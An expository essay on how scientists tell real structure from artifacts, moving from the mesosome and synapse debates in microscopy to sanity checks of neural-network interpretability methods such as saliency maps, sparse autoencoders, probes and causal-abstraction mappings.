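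The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a way to test an image without a theory of the specimen. His *Microscopes* describes small dots called dense bodies, which appear in blood platelets under a low-power electron microscope. To find out whether the microscope had produced the dots, researchers put slices of platelets on a metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices with the electron microscope, then stained them with a fluorescent dye and photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in both sets of photographs.

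Electron transmission and fluorescence are almost unrelated physical processes, so Hacking thinks it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern. His teacher, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts but changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the finished pictures.

This argument holds even if no one knows what the dots are or has the right theory of the microscope. Hacking mentions an instrument that scientists first thought showed the shadows of molecules. They later decided it showed a diffraction pattern, but kept trusting its pictures.

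Microscopists can also use the lettered grid to check their microscopes. Its makers draw it at a large size and shrink it photographically, so they know what a microscope should show. Anatomists studying neurons had no comparable test, because nobody could make two nerve cells that were known to be either joined or separate and then stain them.

Hacking's argument from coincidence works well for ruling out errors in imaging, but less well for ruling out errors in preparing the specimen. Both microscopes examined the same slices, so if cutting or handling the platelets had created the dots, both would have shown them. Hacking says that agreement between instruments gives an excellent reason to believe in a structure, but not a conclusive one.

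He also argues that a microscopist who pushes a fine glass needle into one part of a cell and watches fluid come out there has more reason to believe that part is real than someone who only looks. Hoff made a similar intervention when he made boutons disappear by cutting the sensory roots of cats.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, uses the word "robust" for results that stay the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving them. If each of m methods goes wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them go wrong is

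pᵐ.

If three methods each fail one time in five, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). In the best-known example of this reasoning, from physics, Jean Perrin argued early in the twentieth century that atoms are real because thirteen different methods gave about the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance.

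Wimsatt warns that robustness can be an illusion if the methods only seem independent. His example is twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours some whole populations over others. Almost all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter, but the biologist Michael Wade then found that it had strong effects in laboratory populations of flour beetles. When he re-examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three of them. The models agreed because they shared mistakes, even though some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection.

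### How a shared step weakens agreement

Some invented numbers show how much independence matters. Suppose that a method shows a gap between two cells with probability 0.9 if the gap is real and 0.2 if it is not. A positive result from one method multiplies the odds that the gap is real by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If two methods both show the gap and their errors are independent, the odds increase by a factor of

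(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.81 / 0.04 ≈ 20.

Now suppose that both methods use the same fixative. When there is no real gap, the fixative opens a false one 10 per cent of the time, and both methods show it. This accounts for half of each method's false-positive rate of 0.2. In the other 90 per cent of cases, each method errs independently with probability 1/9, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The probability that both show a false gap is then

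0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.111,

and their agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.81 / 0.111, or about 7. Someone who began with even odds would end up about 88 per cent confident that the gap is real, compared with 95 per cent if the errors were independent.

Adding more methods with the same fixative does not help:

| Number of methods that show the gap | Factor if errors are independent | Factor if half the false positives come from a shared fixative |
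|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 91 | 7.2 |

However many methods agree, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the fixative has caused a false result in all of them. The factor even falls slightly when a third method is added, because each method might also have missed a real gap.

A method that avoids the fixative is much more useful. If it also shows the gap, the factor rises from 7.3 to about 33. If it does not, the factor is multiplied by 0.1 / 0.8 = 1/8 and falls to 0.9, which cancels the two earlier positive results. If the first two methods had been independent, the factor after this negative result would still have been about 2.5 in favour of the gap.

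Microscopists rarely know these probabilities, but they can often find out which steps their methods have in common.

### The bacterial mesosome

Electron microscopists learned from the mesosome how misleading a shared step can be. They believed in this folded bacterial membrane for more than twenty years. Nanninga, one of the first doubters, recalls the episode in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023). Chapman and Hillier described "peripheral bodies" in bacteria in 1953. In 1958 Antoinette Ryter and colleagues published a better way to fix bacteria with osmium tetroxide, which let microscopists see inside them in thin sections. Fitz-James found a membranous body in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* in 1960 and named it the mesosome. The next year Woutera van Iterson in Amsterdam called such bodies chondrioids because she thought they were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria.

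Mesosomes also seemed to have a function. In 1963 François Jacob and colleagues proposed that a bacterium attaches its DNA to its membrane and separates the two copies by growing new membrane between them. Ryter cut serial sections of *Bacillus subtilis* in which mesosomes seemed to connect the DNA to the cell membrane. In the model based on these sections, the mesosome divides in two and the copies of the DNA move apart. The mesosome had passed all three of Bechtel's tests, because it was well defined, appeared under a variety of conditions and fitted a plausible theory.

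Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began studying *B. subtilis* by freeze-fracture in about 1967. In freeze-fracture, the microscopist freezes living cells, breaks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and examines the replica. The method needs no chemical fixative. Its developers had found that frozen yeast cells could grow again after thawing, so the freezing did not do them much damage.

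Nanninga found no mesosomes in the unfixed bacteria. When he treated the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, mesosomes appeared.

The osmium-treated cells were an essential control because they showed that freeze-fracture can reveal mesosomes. The fixative was then the main difference between the two groups. The comparison did not quite rule out the possibility that mesosomes are real but fragile structures that osmium preserves and freezing destroys. The recovery of frozen yeast made this less likely, though yeast is not a bacterium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other experiments then showed that the fixatives directly damage biological membranes.

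Nanninga's conference talks met with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. He softened the last sentence of his 1971 paper to say only that "some care is needed" in interpreting mesosomes in chemically fixed material. By the mid-1980s microbiologists had generally accepted that mesosomes were artifacts.

*Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures*, a later study of internal membranes in cells other than bacteria, reports convoluted membranes after chemical fixation but never after high-pressure freezing. It suggests that fixation draws water out of a compartment without shortening the membrane around it, so the membrane has to fold. Something similar may happen in bacteria.

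An artifact can still provide information about the specimen. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports many mesosome-like structures in *B. subtilis* treated with diaphorin, which inhibits the bacterium's growth, but no conspicuous ones in untreated cells. Diaphorin may fold the membrane directly or only make it easier for a fixative to do so. Either way, it has changed the membrane. The flattened vesicles in chemically fixed inhibitory synapses are informative in the same way.

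Mesosome-like folds have also appeared without any fixative. For *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (2026), Afonso, Botting and colleagues froze bacteria from drinking water in liquid ethane and imaged them without stain. In 56 three-dimensional images they found folds of the inner membrane, mostly near the ends of the cells. Chemical fixation cannot have caused these folds, but handling might have contributed, because the team moved the bacteria from agar into a salt solution before freezing. The finding shows that a folded membrane is not always an artifact. It does not establish that the original mesosomes were real, because *D. acidovorans* belongs to a different group from *B. subtilis* and has a second, outer membrane.

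### The debate over the mesosome

In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome to argue against robustness. For about fifteen years, microscopists had prepared bacteria by various techniques and treated the results as consistent evidence that mesosomes exist. Rasmussen argued that if robustness were a good test of reality, it should not have failed here. Nederbragt's *Strategies to Improve the Reliability of a Theory* (2003) explains that Rasmussen thought the outcome depended on shifting standards of evidence and on negotiation within research groups.

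In *Defending Robustness*, Culp (1994) replied that Rasmussen had not followed the literature far enough. She argued that the evidence against mesosomes eventually became more robust than the evidence for them. The techniques that showed mesosomes were mostly variations on chemical fixation and relied on similar assumptions. Freeze-fracture did not show them, and biochemists could not find a distinctive function for them.

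The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Culp needs a way to measure which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust, and nobody has one. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga raises the related problem that evidence from different techniques often conflicts. A proper measure would need the kind of error rates that are made up in the calculation above. But a rough comparison may be enough when almost all the evidence on one side depends on a single step.

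Robert Hudson argued that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", not robustness, to decide whether mesosomes were real. They trusted results when they had reason to think the process that produced them was reliable. At first they thought chemical fixation was reliable, but they changed their minds when experiments showed that it produced mesosomes. The philosopher Marcel Weber similarly regards these experiments as an ordinary demonstration of cause and effect.

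Nederbragt, an experimental biologist, objects that researchers do not re-examine a trusted method without a reason. The publications Hudson relies on appeared after others had raised doubts about mesosomes. On this view, those doubts led researchers to examine fixatives closely, not the other way around.

Hudson went further in a later book, *Seeing Things*, arguing that scientists should rely on the best available method and ignore the rest. Stegenga's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers with a medical example. In it, a small randomised trial finds that a drug reduces the risk of death by 2 per cent, while ten large studies using a less trusted method find that it increases the risk by 1 per cent. Doctors should surely not ignore the ten studies. Stegenga has criticised robustness himself, but he concludes that it is useful though fallible.

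Hudson and Weber seem right that Nanninga's experiment settled the question. Changing one step made the structure appear, which is stronger evidence than any count of techniques for and against. But comparing independent methods also mattered, because the conflict between freeze-fracture and thin sections gave microbiologists a reason to suspect the fixative. Rasmussen's objection works against the idea that any agreement between techniques is enough. It is weaker against Wimsatt, who required the techniques to be independent and warned that researchers often misjudge this.

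### Which errors the nerve stains shared

The nerve stains were more independent as evidence for some claims than for others. They were fairly independent for the claim that certain axons end around the Purkinje cells. The black reaction, methylene blue and reduced silver can each miss the end of a fibre, but for different reasons, so their failures would be unlikely to produce the same basket of fibres around the same kind of cell.

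An anatomist comparing stains still has to decide that two different-looking images show the same thing. Soler (2012), in *The Solidity of Scientific Achievements*, points out that different techniques seldom give identical results, so researchers have to interpret them before they can say that the results agree. An axon ending may look like a solid black twig with one stain and a ring of fibrils with another. The baskets were fairly easy to match across stains because they have a distinctive shape and position. Matching was harder for Bethe's surface net, which Cajal thought Bethe had mistaken for axon endings.

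All the stains had a much more serious limitation as evidence that neurons touch without fusing. Anatomists viewed them through a light microscope, which cannot resolve a gap of 20 nanometres. If a junction looks the same whether or not the cells are fused, its appearance is not evidence either way, even when ten stains agree. Cajal's search for fusions with five stains was therefore good evidence against wide bridges between neurons but almost none against very thin ones.

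The single black cells on Golgi's slides are a partial exception, because the evidence there is how far the silver spreads rather than what the lens can resolve.

### The same test applied to the synaptic cleft

Early electron micrographs of synapses consistently showed two membranes with a space between them, but nearly all came from tissue fixed with osmium tetroxide, the fixative that produced mesosomes.

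The synaptic cleft was still present in Van Harreveld's frozen cerebellum. Nanninga later applied the same kind of test to bacteria and got the opposite result. Micrographs of chemically fixed brain had therefore shown the cleft accurately but not the space between cells elsewhere, so it would have been a mistake to trust or reject chemical fixation as a whole.

Wimsatt argues that disagreement can be as useful as agreement. If two instruments measure the same thing and give different results, at least one must be distorting it, and the difference may show how. Van Harreveld's work began with such a disagreement, between the micrographs and physiologists' measurements in living tissue.

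His frozen tissue was still treated with osmium, a shared step that cryo-electron tomography later eliminated. Researchers can also grind up brain tissue and recover nerve endings with a piece of the receiving cell's membrane still attached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody managed to isolate mesosomes, although biologists routinely recover nuclei and mitochondria from broken cells. Isolating the attached membranes is further evidence that they belong together, but not proof, because grinding could create artifacts of its own.

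Eccles's argument that electric current needs a path between the membranes does not depend on microscopy. It supports the existence of a space at excitatory synapses, but not the exact width of 20 nanometres.

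## Interpretability methods that find structure in random neural networks

Anatomists could not test the black reaction on nerve cells already known to be fused or separate. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can run this kind of test by applying their method to a network that has learned nothing. In several well-known cases, the results still looked convincing.

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, often after replacing negative sums with zero. The units' results for a particular input are the network's activations. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the network gives good answers. A large network has billions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them directly. Researchers therefore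 use interpretability methods, which are procedures for finding out what a network computes or represents internally.

A network with the same layers but random weights can serve as a null model, a comparison system known to lack the structure being looked for. For example, it has not learned to recognise birds or to tell a positive film review from a negative one.

### Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders

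A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually an image, that mattered most to the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S is the network's score for "bird" and xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, the map shows

∂S / ∂xᵢ,

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which gives cleaner pictures. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients for scaled copies of the image and multiplies the total by the image itself.

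A probe is a small separate model, often a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. If it correctly classifies reviews outside its training data as favourable or unfavourable, the activations contain information about the difference, though the network may never use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activity as a few active features out of many. It approximates the list of activations x in one layer as

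x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed pattern of activation, called a feature direction, and each z is the strength of that pattern. There may be 30 or 60 times as many patterns as numbers in x, but training keeps nearly all the z values at zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to say what they have in common. Because there are tens of thousands of features, they usually have a language model write the descriptions, and test whether a model can use each description to predict where the feature will be active.

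### Saliency maps that survive randomisation

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random ones in 17 steps, working back from the output, and redrew the saliency maps at each step. Maps based on the plain gradient changed a great deal, but those from Guided Backpropagation stayed much the same even when every weight was random.

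In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps, but the positive and negative values became scrambled almost at once. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the scrambling.

In a second test, they trained networks to memorise training images with shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had classified it correctly.

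Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a neural network. They showed why the two look alike for a network with a single layer of small filters. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. In an evenly lit area the same units are active everywhere, but at an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map whatever the weights are. Methods that multiply by the image reproduce it for an even simpler reason. Black pixels have the value zero, so the product there is also zero, and a white digit on a black background gives a map shaped like the digit.

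Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that if a digit is the only thing in an image, a good map of either a trained or a random network might highlight it, so the similarity could be due to the images and not the method. They designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to only part of the image. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided Backpropagation's map of the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map of a random network covered both objects.

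This shows that Guided Backpropagation can be sensitive to what a network has learned, so Adebayo and colleagues went too far in calling it independent of the model. But for the many photographs that show a single object in the middle, a trained and a random network can give nearly the same map, so a sensible-looking map is not evidence of what the network learned.

Later researchers have added controls for this problem. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a weather-forecasting network and to five randomised copies of it, then compares the resulting maps with each other and with the input. The maps had almost no spatial resemblance to the weather data, so in this case the method was not just reproducing its input.

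### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on four altered versions:

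- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which marked tokens had actually activated the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the curves behind these scores overlapped for the trained and random versions, while the noise control stayed close to guessing. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

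| Measure | Random versions compared with trained | Noise control |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict activity | Similar, especially in large models | Near chance |
| How accurately the autoencoder reproduces activations | Broadly similar | Often much worse |
| Variety of tokens that activate a feature | Lower, and does not rise with depth | High in every layer |

Only the last measure clearly separated the random models from the trained ones. Heap and colleagues calculated it as the entropy

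H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

One feature from an untrained model was most active on the word "trainers", in sentences about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A description that mentions the word can predict the feature's activity very well, so the description scores did not reflect the feature's failure to distinguish the word's meanings. Trained models also have plenty of single-word features, so an average score can hide their more interesting features.

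Researchers can also check a feature by retraining the autoencoder from a different random start and seeing whether the feature reappears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this 96 times on one layer of the trained language model GPT-2. A typical feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments or punctuation, and their descriptions predicted their activity less well.

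### Reading sentiment from a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

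The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences, after randomizing its weights. The random network processed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and its activations were averaged over each sentence. In various layers, some components of the activity correlated with whether a review was favourable, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

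The two results have different causes. Among 200 unrelated comparisons, about ten should pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance, and a standard correction, deliberately omitted from the paper, removes most of them. The probe probably succeeded because a random network still responds differently to different words. "Awful" and "wonderful" change the average in different ways, and the probe can learn which change goes with which kind of review.

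*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes comparing a result with random networks instead of with guessing. A researcher applies the whole method to B random networks, counts how many score at least as well as the trained one, and calculates

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe:

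| What the probe predicts | Network | Result against simple guessing | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Better in every layer | No layer clearly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia, 160 million weights | Much better | Better in the final layers |

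BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the sentiment result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, so a more sensitive test might have detected what it learned. For the geographical probe, the random networks kept their trained embeddings, so the comparison tests only what the layers after the embeddings add. The embeddings alone already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location.

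According to the paper, no artifacts of this kind can remain when the comparison networks are fully random. This claim is too strong, because at a 5 per cent threshold the test can still pass up to one in 20 spurious findings.

### Structure that was already in the input

The best reply on behalf of these methods is that a random network preserves much of the real structure in its input. Heap and colleagues give a simple algebraic version. Suppose that the input to a layer is

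x = Dz + noise,

where z lists a few active features and D contains their directions. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

An untrained layer changes the directions of the features in its input, but the same few remain active. A sparse autoencoder may therefore find them correctly even though the layer has learned nothing.

Some of the apparent structure may come from the way the network is built, not just from structure preserved from the input. When Heap and colleagues passed pure noise through a small random network, the output became nearly as easy to describe with a few features as the output from structured data. They leave open which cause matters more in language models.

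The results also depend on the kind of input. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen's group in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. They suggest that rare words often carry a distinct meaning, whereas a useful chess idea, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. If so, a random network passes on ready-made concepts from text but not from chess positions.

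A feature for "trainers" in a random network is thus a correct finding about the text. It is an artifact only when someone studying the effects of training presents it as something the network learned.

The comparison with nerve stains shows that a clear, orderly picture is not evidence that a method reveals the thing being studied. Mesosomes looked sharp and regular, and so does the outline of a bird in the saliency map of a random network. But the fixative created the mesosomes, whereas the bird is in the photograph. Failing a random-weight test does not make all of a method's results false, just as mesosomes did not discredit every picture of fixed tissue.

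Attention maps show how strongly a language model draws on each token when it processes another, and researchers often interpret them as showing grammatical relations. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) found that the maps still looked grammatical after the team shuffled the tokens' embeddings or added noise.

The team's second result is weaker than they suggest. They trained models to predict properties of things, such as what a dog eats, from word embeddings, and wrote that shuffled properties were nearly as predictable as real ones. But on one list of properties, the score was 0.10 for shuffled properties and 0.25 for real ones.

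### Choosing what to randomise

A null model can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations, whose solutions mostly vary smoothly in space and time. Shuffling the values of a concept destroys this smoothness, so every concept in the study easily beat its shuffled version. The paper instead compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds 95 per cent of the results from those networks.

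*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, and another let them move only near their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on how well descriptions of features predicted their activity (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

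These comparisons make the random directions look better than they are. The close matches in description and editing scores came from the version whose directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. A turn that large can bring a direction to a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful one, where 1 means identical. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With fixed directions, the editing score fell to around 0.6.

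They also tested the autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, so the right answer was known in advance, as with Hacking's lettered grid. When some features were much rarer than others, the autoencoders reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Yet three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that further training on example answers changes a model's activity far more than repeating the same training does. The change was 15.9 standard deviations from the normal variation between runs with a trained autoencoder, and 16.9 with random directions on a slightly different measure. The change in the model was real, but because random directions also detected it, the detection is no evidence that the autoencoder's features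 are meaningful.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, randomised the choice of words instead of the network. They looked only at whether each activation was positive or negative, and described a concept, such as animals or emotions, by the signs that its words share. They accepted a concept only if it beat 100 random word sets of the same size. All 175 concepts passed in trained models from the Qwen and Gemma families, as did the 171 they could test in a Mistral model. The shared signs are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the test does not show which part of the model produced them. The concepts also passed using only the embeddings, so they could have been present before the first layer.

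## Rival explanations of one neural network and what could decide between them

Comparison with random networks helps less when a network has learned its task and several incompatible accounts of how it works all pass the usual tests. This situation is the closest parallel to the dispute between Golgi and Cajal. In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable, meaning that the possible observations do not single out one account.

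### Counting the explanations of a small network

XOR ("exclusive or") is a function of two inputs, A and B, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It can be built from simpler logical steps in more than one way. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 when either is true.

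| A, B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers always agree but the steps in between do not, so it seems reasonable to ask which algorithm a given network uses.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they tried both strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

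One strategy starts with a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's units and connections. Researchers ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 of them still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the units in each of these 85 circuits as logical steps that matched the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 valid labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

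The other strategy starts with an algorithm and searches the network for the algorithm's intermediate values. In the test, called an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, the intermediate value "A or B" is 1 for the input (1, 0), so copying it into a run on (0, 0) should change the output from 0 to 1. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms, although they counted 56 that a network of this depth could hold. They found 159 ways to map these two onto parts of the network that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

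The number of circuits probably overstates the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if the only difference is an extra connection that does nothing. The two algorithms do differ, however, and both passed.

Larger networks also had more rival explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

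Large language models might have fewer rival explanations, because they have to use the same units for many tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these can be combined with all of the earlier layers to form a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least as many.

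### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why one network can have several explanations. In underspecification, the researcher allows so many kinds of explanation that many of them fit the data. This mainly affects probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, and the proposed remedy is to allow fewer kinds, for example only simple ones. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects experiments that delete or replace parts of the network, and the proposed remedy is to try more interventions and target them better.

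The paper's example of overdetermination has an input X that is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is "A or B". If a researcher deletes only one of the units, the output is still correct. Three circuits therefore pass the deletion test: A alone, B alone, and both together.

The researcher can decide between the circuits by intervening on A and B. If she forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network's output becomes 1, whereas the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. Choosing the smallest circuit would wrongly discard the one with both, and it would not separate the other two, because A and B are identical.

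It is obvious which interventions to try in this example, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish between the candidate explanations. Richer tests can also fail to single out one explanation, since the 159 mappings in the XOR network had already passed interchange interventions.

### Mappings that fit any network

An algorithm's intermediate value may be spread across several units, so researchers usually convert the network's internal state into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two runs, and convert the result back. In the common method, distributed alignment search, the conversion is linear (in effect a rotation), and the researcher trains it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

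Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that performs the task if the translation can be any reversible function. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and has, for each possible output, a state that leads to it. A flexible enough translation can then compute the algorithm itself, by recovering the input from the state and replacing that state with one that gives the required answer.

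They also trained such mappings on language models. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is Juana. Flexible mappings reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. In a model with 410 million weights, a flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of a linear mapping rose roughly as the model's performance did.

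The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the experiments, the flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. One algorithm for another task never got far above 50 per cent with any mapping tested, though Sutter and colleagues think a larger mapping would have worked.

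The choice of mapping can still change what a researcher concludes. In the task just mentioned, a small network receives four items and has to judge whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers are the same. With a linear mapping, the two separate answers were easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third, but this difference disappeared with a flexible mapping. A researcher would therefore have reason to conclude that the network has combined the answers by the third layer only by assuming linearity.

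Assuming linearity seems a sensible default for language models, but it is not always right. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small recurrent networks in which the direction of a pattern encodes which symbol the network has seen and the pattern's size encodes the symbol's place in the sequence. A linear search would miss this. They know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, although most researchers have used linear tools to search those models.

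Reading grammar into attention maps also depends on an assumption, that the activity at each position still represents the word that was there at the start. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers each position held a mixture of activity from many positions.

### Features that change with the starting point

Sparse autoencoders can give different results even when they share the same assumptions, that few features are active at a time and that each feature has one direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one and counted a feature as shared if the matched directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is an angle of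 at most about 46 degrees.

By this lenient standard, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features on a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Adding more runs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. After nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in an average run still had no counterpart in any of the others.

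Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the nearest feature in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, often in other languages. A second run may therefore not find the same feature, even if that feature is easy to describe. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable features than the newer type that Paulo and Belrose mainly used.

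Gerasimov and colleagues found much higher agreement in GPT-2, but they used a different matching rule and smaller autoencoders, so the figures are hard to compare. More usefully, they found that the features that almost never reappear differ individually from run to run but together cover much the same region of the space of possible activity. These unstable features also matter less to the autoencoder's reconstruction. Deleting them harmed it far less than deleting stable features, even though the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active.

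Much of the variation between runs therefore seems to come from the choice of axes, at least in GPT-2. That is reassuring for researchers who want to know which region of activity matters, but not for those who want a definitive list of the concepts a model uses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model truly uses.

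### A dispute over three units

An argument that began in 2023 shows how far people can disagree about a network with nothing left to discover. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. H₁ holds x, H₂ always holds 0, and H₃ holds x. The output is

0 × H₁ + 2 × H₂ + 1 × H₃ = x.

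Anyone reading the weights would conclude that H₃ carries x to the output. But suppose a researcher tests the direction that mixes H₁ and H₂ equally, and copies the value along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction appears to carry x, although H₃ still holds the old value. The intervention changed the output because it used the variation in H₁, which cannot affect the output, to activate H₂, which can but is normally inactive. The network does not ordinarily use this pathway.

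Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They reported the same effect in a part of GPT-2 that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task with two names.

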